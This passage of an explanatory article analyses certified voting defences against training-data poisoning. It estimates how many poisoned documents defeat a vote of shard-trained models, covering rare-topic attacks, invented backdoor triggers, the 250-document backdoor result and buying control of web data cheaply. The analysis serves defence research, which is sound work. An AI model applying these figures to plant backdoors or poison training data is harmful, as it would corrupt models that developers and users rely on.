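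Where it holds, voting comes close to the best possible defence. If $N$ records are split into $S=N/n$ shards of $n$ records each, the certificate is about half the winner's lead, as a share of the votes, multiplied by $N/n$. In the earlier example of 50 models, "cat" led by 19 votes, or 38%. Half of that share gives $0.19\times50=9.5$, which matches the certificate for nine changes.

### Why rare cases are hardest to protect

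The conjecture applies to one input at a time, and $n$ counts random records from the whole dataset. Suppose a million training documents include 100,000 about a common illness and ten about a rare one. If nothing else in the data helps with the rare illness, a learner needs about 100,000 random documents to see one about it, so $N/n$ is about ten. An attacker who replaces those ten documents controls everything the model learns about the rare illness. Ten replacements would hardly affect what it learns about the common one.

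More clean data of the same kind raises both figures in proportion, so the rare case stays 10,000 times easier to attack. A better learner can help by drawing on related documents, which lowers $n$. Backdoors are an extreme case because the attacker invents the trigger. If a string never occurs in the clean data, the attacker's documents are the only ones that show what should follow it. The clean data can protect the model only indirectly, by teaching it to ignore unfamiliar strings in general.

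### Attacks on overall accuracy

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that the conjecture may be too pessimistic about attacks on a model's overall accuracy. The conjecture lets the attacker use different poison against each input, as do separate certificates for each test image. Many attackers are also limited to inserting records, which is weaker than replacing them.

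With 500 shards on CIFAR10, 250 poisoned records are enough to reduce the certified accuracy to zero. But the strongest known attack on overall accuracy used 3% poison, about 1,500 records, and reduced the accuracy of an undefended network from 95% to 81%. A much stronger attack may exist, but Suya and colleagues consider it unlikely that 250 records could reduce actual accuracy to zero.

They also found that the number of clean records a task needs, $n$, does not fully determine its vulnerability. In an experiment with the handwritten digits 1 and 7, they let poisoned images contain pixel values up to three times the normal maximum. The clean data and $n$ stayed the same, but the error caused by 3% poison doubled from 2.2 to 4.4 percentage points. Real images can't contain such values, so the experiment only demonstrates the principle. In practice $n$ is also usually unknown, so it is hard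 to calculate a number from the conjecture. The criticism gives little reason to worry less about backdoors and other targeted attacks, where the attacker needs to change only a few predictions.

### Why 250 documents require 501 models

Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor uses 250 documents, which can change 250 votes if they all fall into different shards. The winner then needs a lead of $2\times250+1=501$ votes to stay ahead, so the defence needs at least 501 separately trained models, even if they vote unanimously.

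Real models disagree, so the developer needs more of them. If 80% vote for the winner and 20% for a single rival, the lead is 60% of the votes and the developer needs 835 models. Altering an existing document can affect two shards, so it counts as two changes. Knowing the source of each document matters far more than either of these factors.

| How 250 poisoned documents enter | Shards affected | Models needed if unanimous | Models needed if 80% agree |
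|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted, shards by content | 250 | 501 | 835 |
| Altered, shards by content | 500 | 1,001 | about 1,670 |
| Inserted by ten sources, shards by source | 10 | 21 | 35 |
| Inserted by one source, shards by source | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Souly and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens. For each of the 501 models to match it, the corpus would need about 130 trillion tokens, and training would take 501 times as much computation.

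### Whether more data solves the problem

A hopeful reply to this calculation is that a large enough corpus should be safe. If a defence can tolerate about $N/n$ poisoned records, its tolerance grows with the training set, while the number of documents the attack needs seems to stay nearly constant. For example, if a useful model needs 200,000 documents, a corpus of a billion documents provides 5,000 shards, and a unanimous vote among the models trained on them withstands 2,499 insertions.

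The reply assumes that $n$ stays fixed, but developers collect more data to train more capable models. If each voter needs ten times as much data, a corpus ten times larger provides only the same number of shards. For rare subjects, $n$ may already be so large that, even with a huge corpus, the defence tolerates only a few poisoned documents.

The near-constant count also comes from attacks on ordinary training. If a vote is certified against 2,499 insertions, an attacker will try to insert more, and a larger corpus usually gives him more places to do so. In the example from Carlini and colleagues, an attacker could have bought control of 40,000 images, or 0.01% of a collection, for $60. If these fell into different shards, even a unanimous vote would need 80,001 models to withstand them, with about 5,000 images each. If the collection doubled and the attacker still controlled 0.01% of it,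 the vote would need twice as many models, each still with about 5,000 images. In such cases the defence depends on the attacker's share of the data, which a larger corpus does not reduce.

The reply is much more convincing for fine-tuning on a narrow task. Souly and colleagues needed at most about 90 poisoned examples, even when the dataset held 100,000 examples in total. Withstanding that many requires a unanimous vote of 181 models, each trained on about 550 examples. Ghitu and Wicker's tool-calling models learned from only 100 examples each, and a vote among 500 of them still chose the right tool 67% of the time. A developer can raise the certificate further by collecting more examples from known suppliers, as long as no supplier's share grows. The certificate still doesn't cover the base model that all the voters share.
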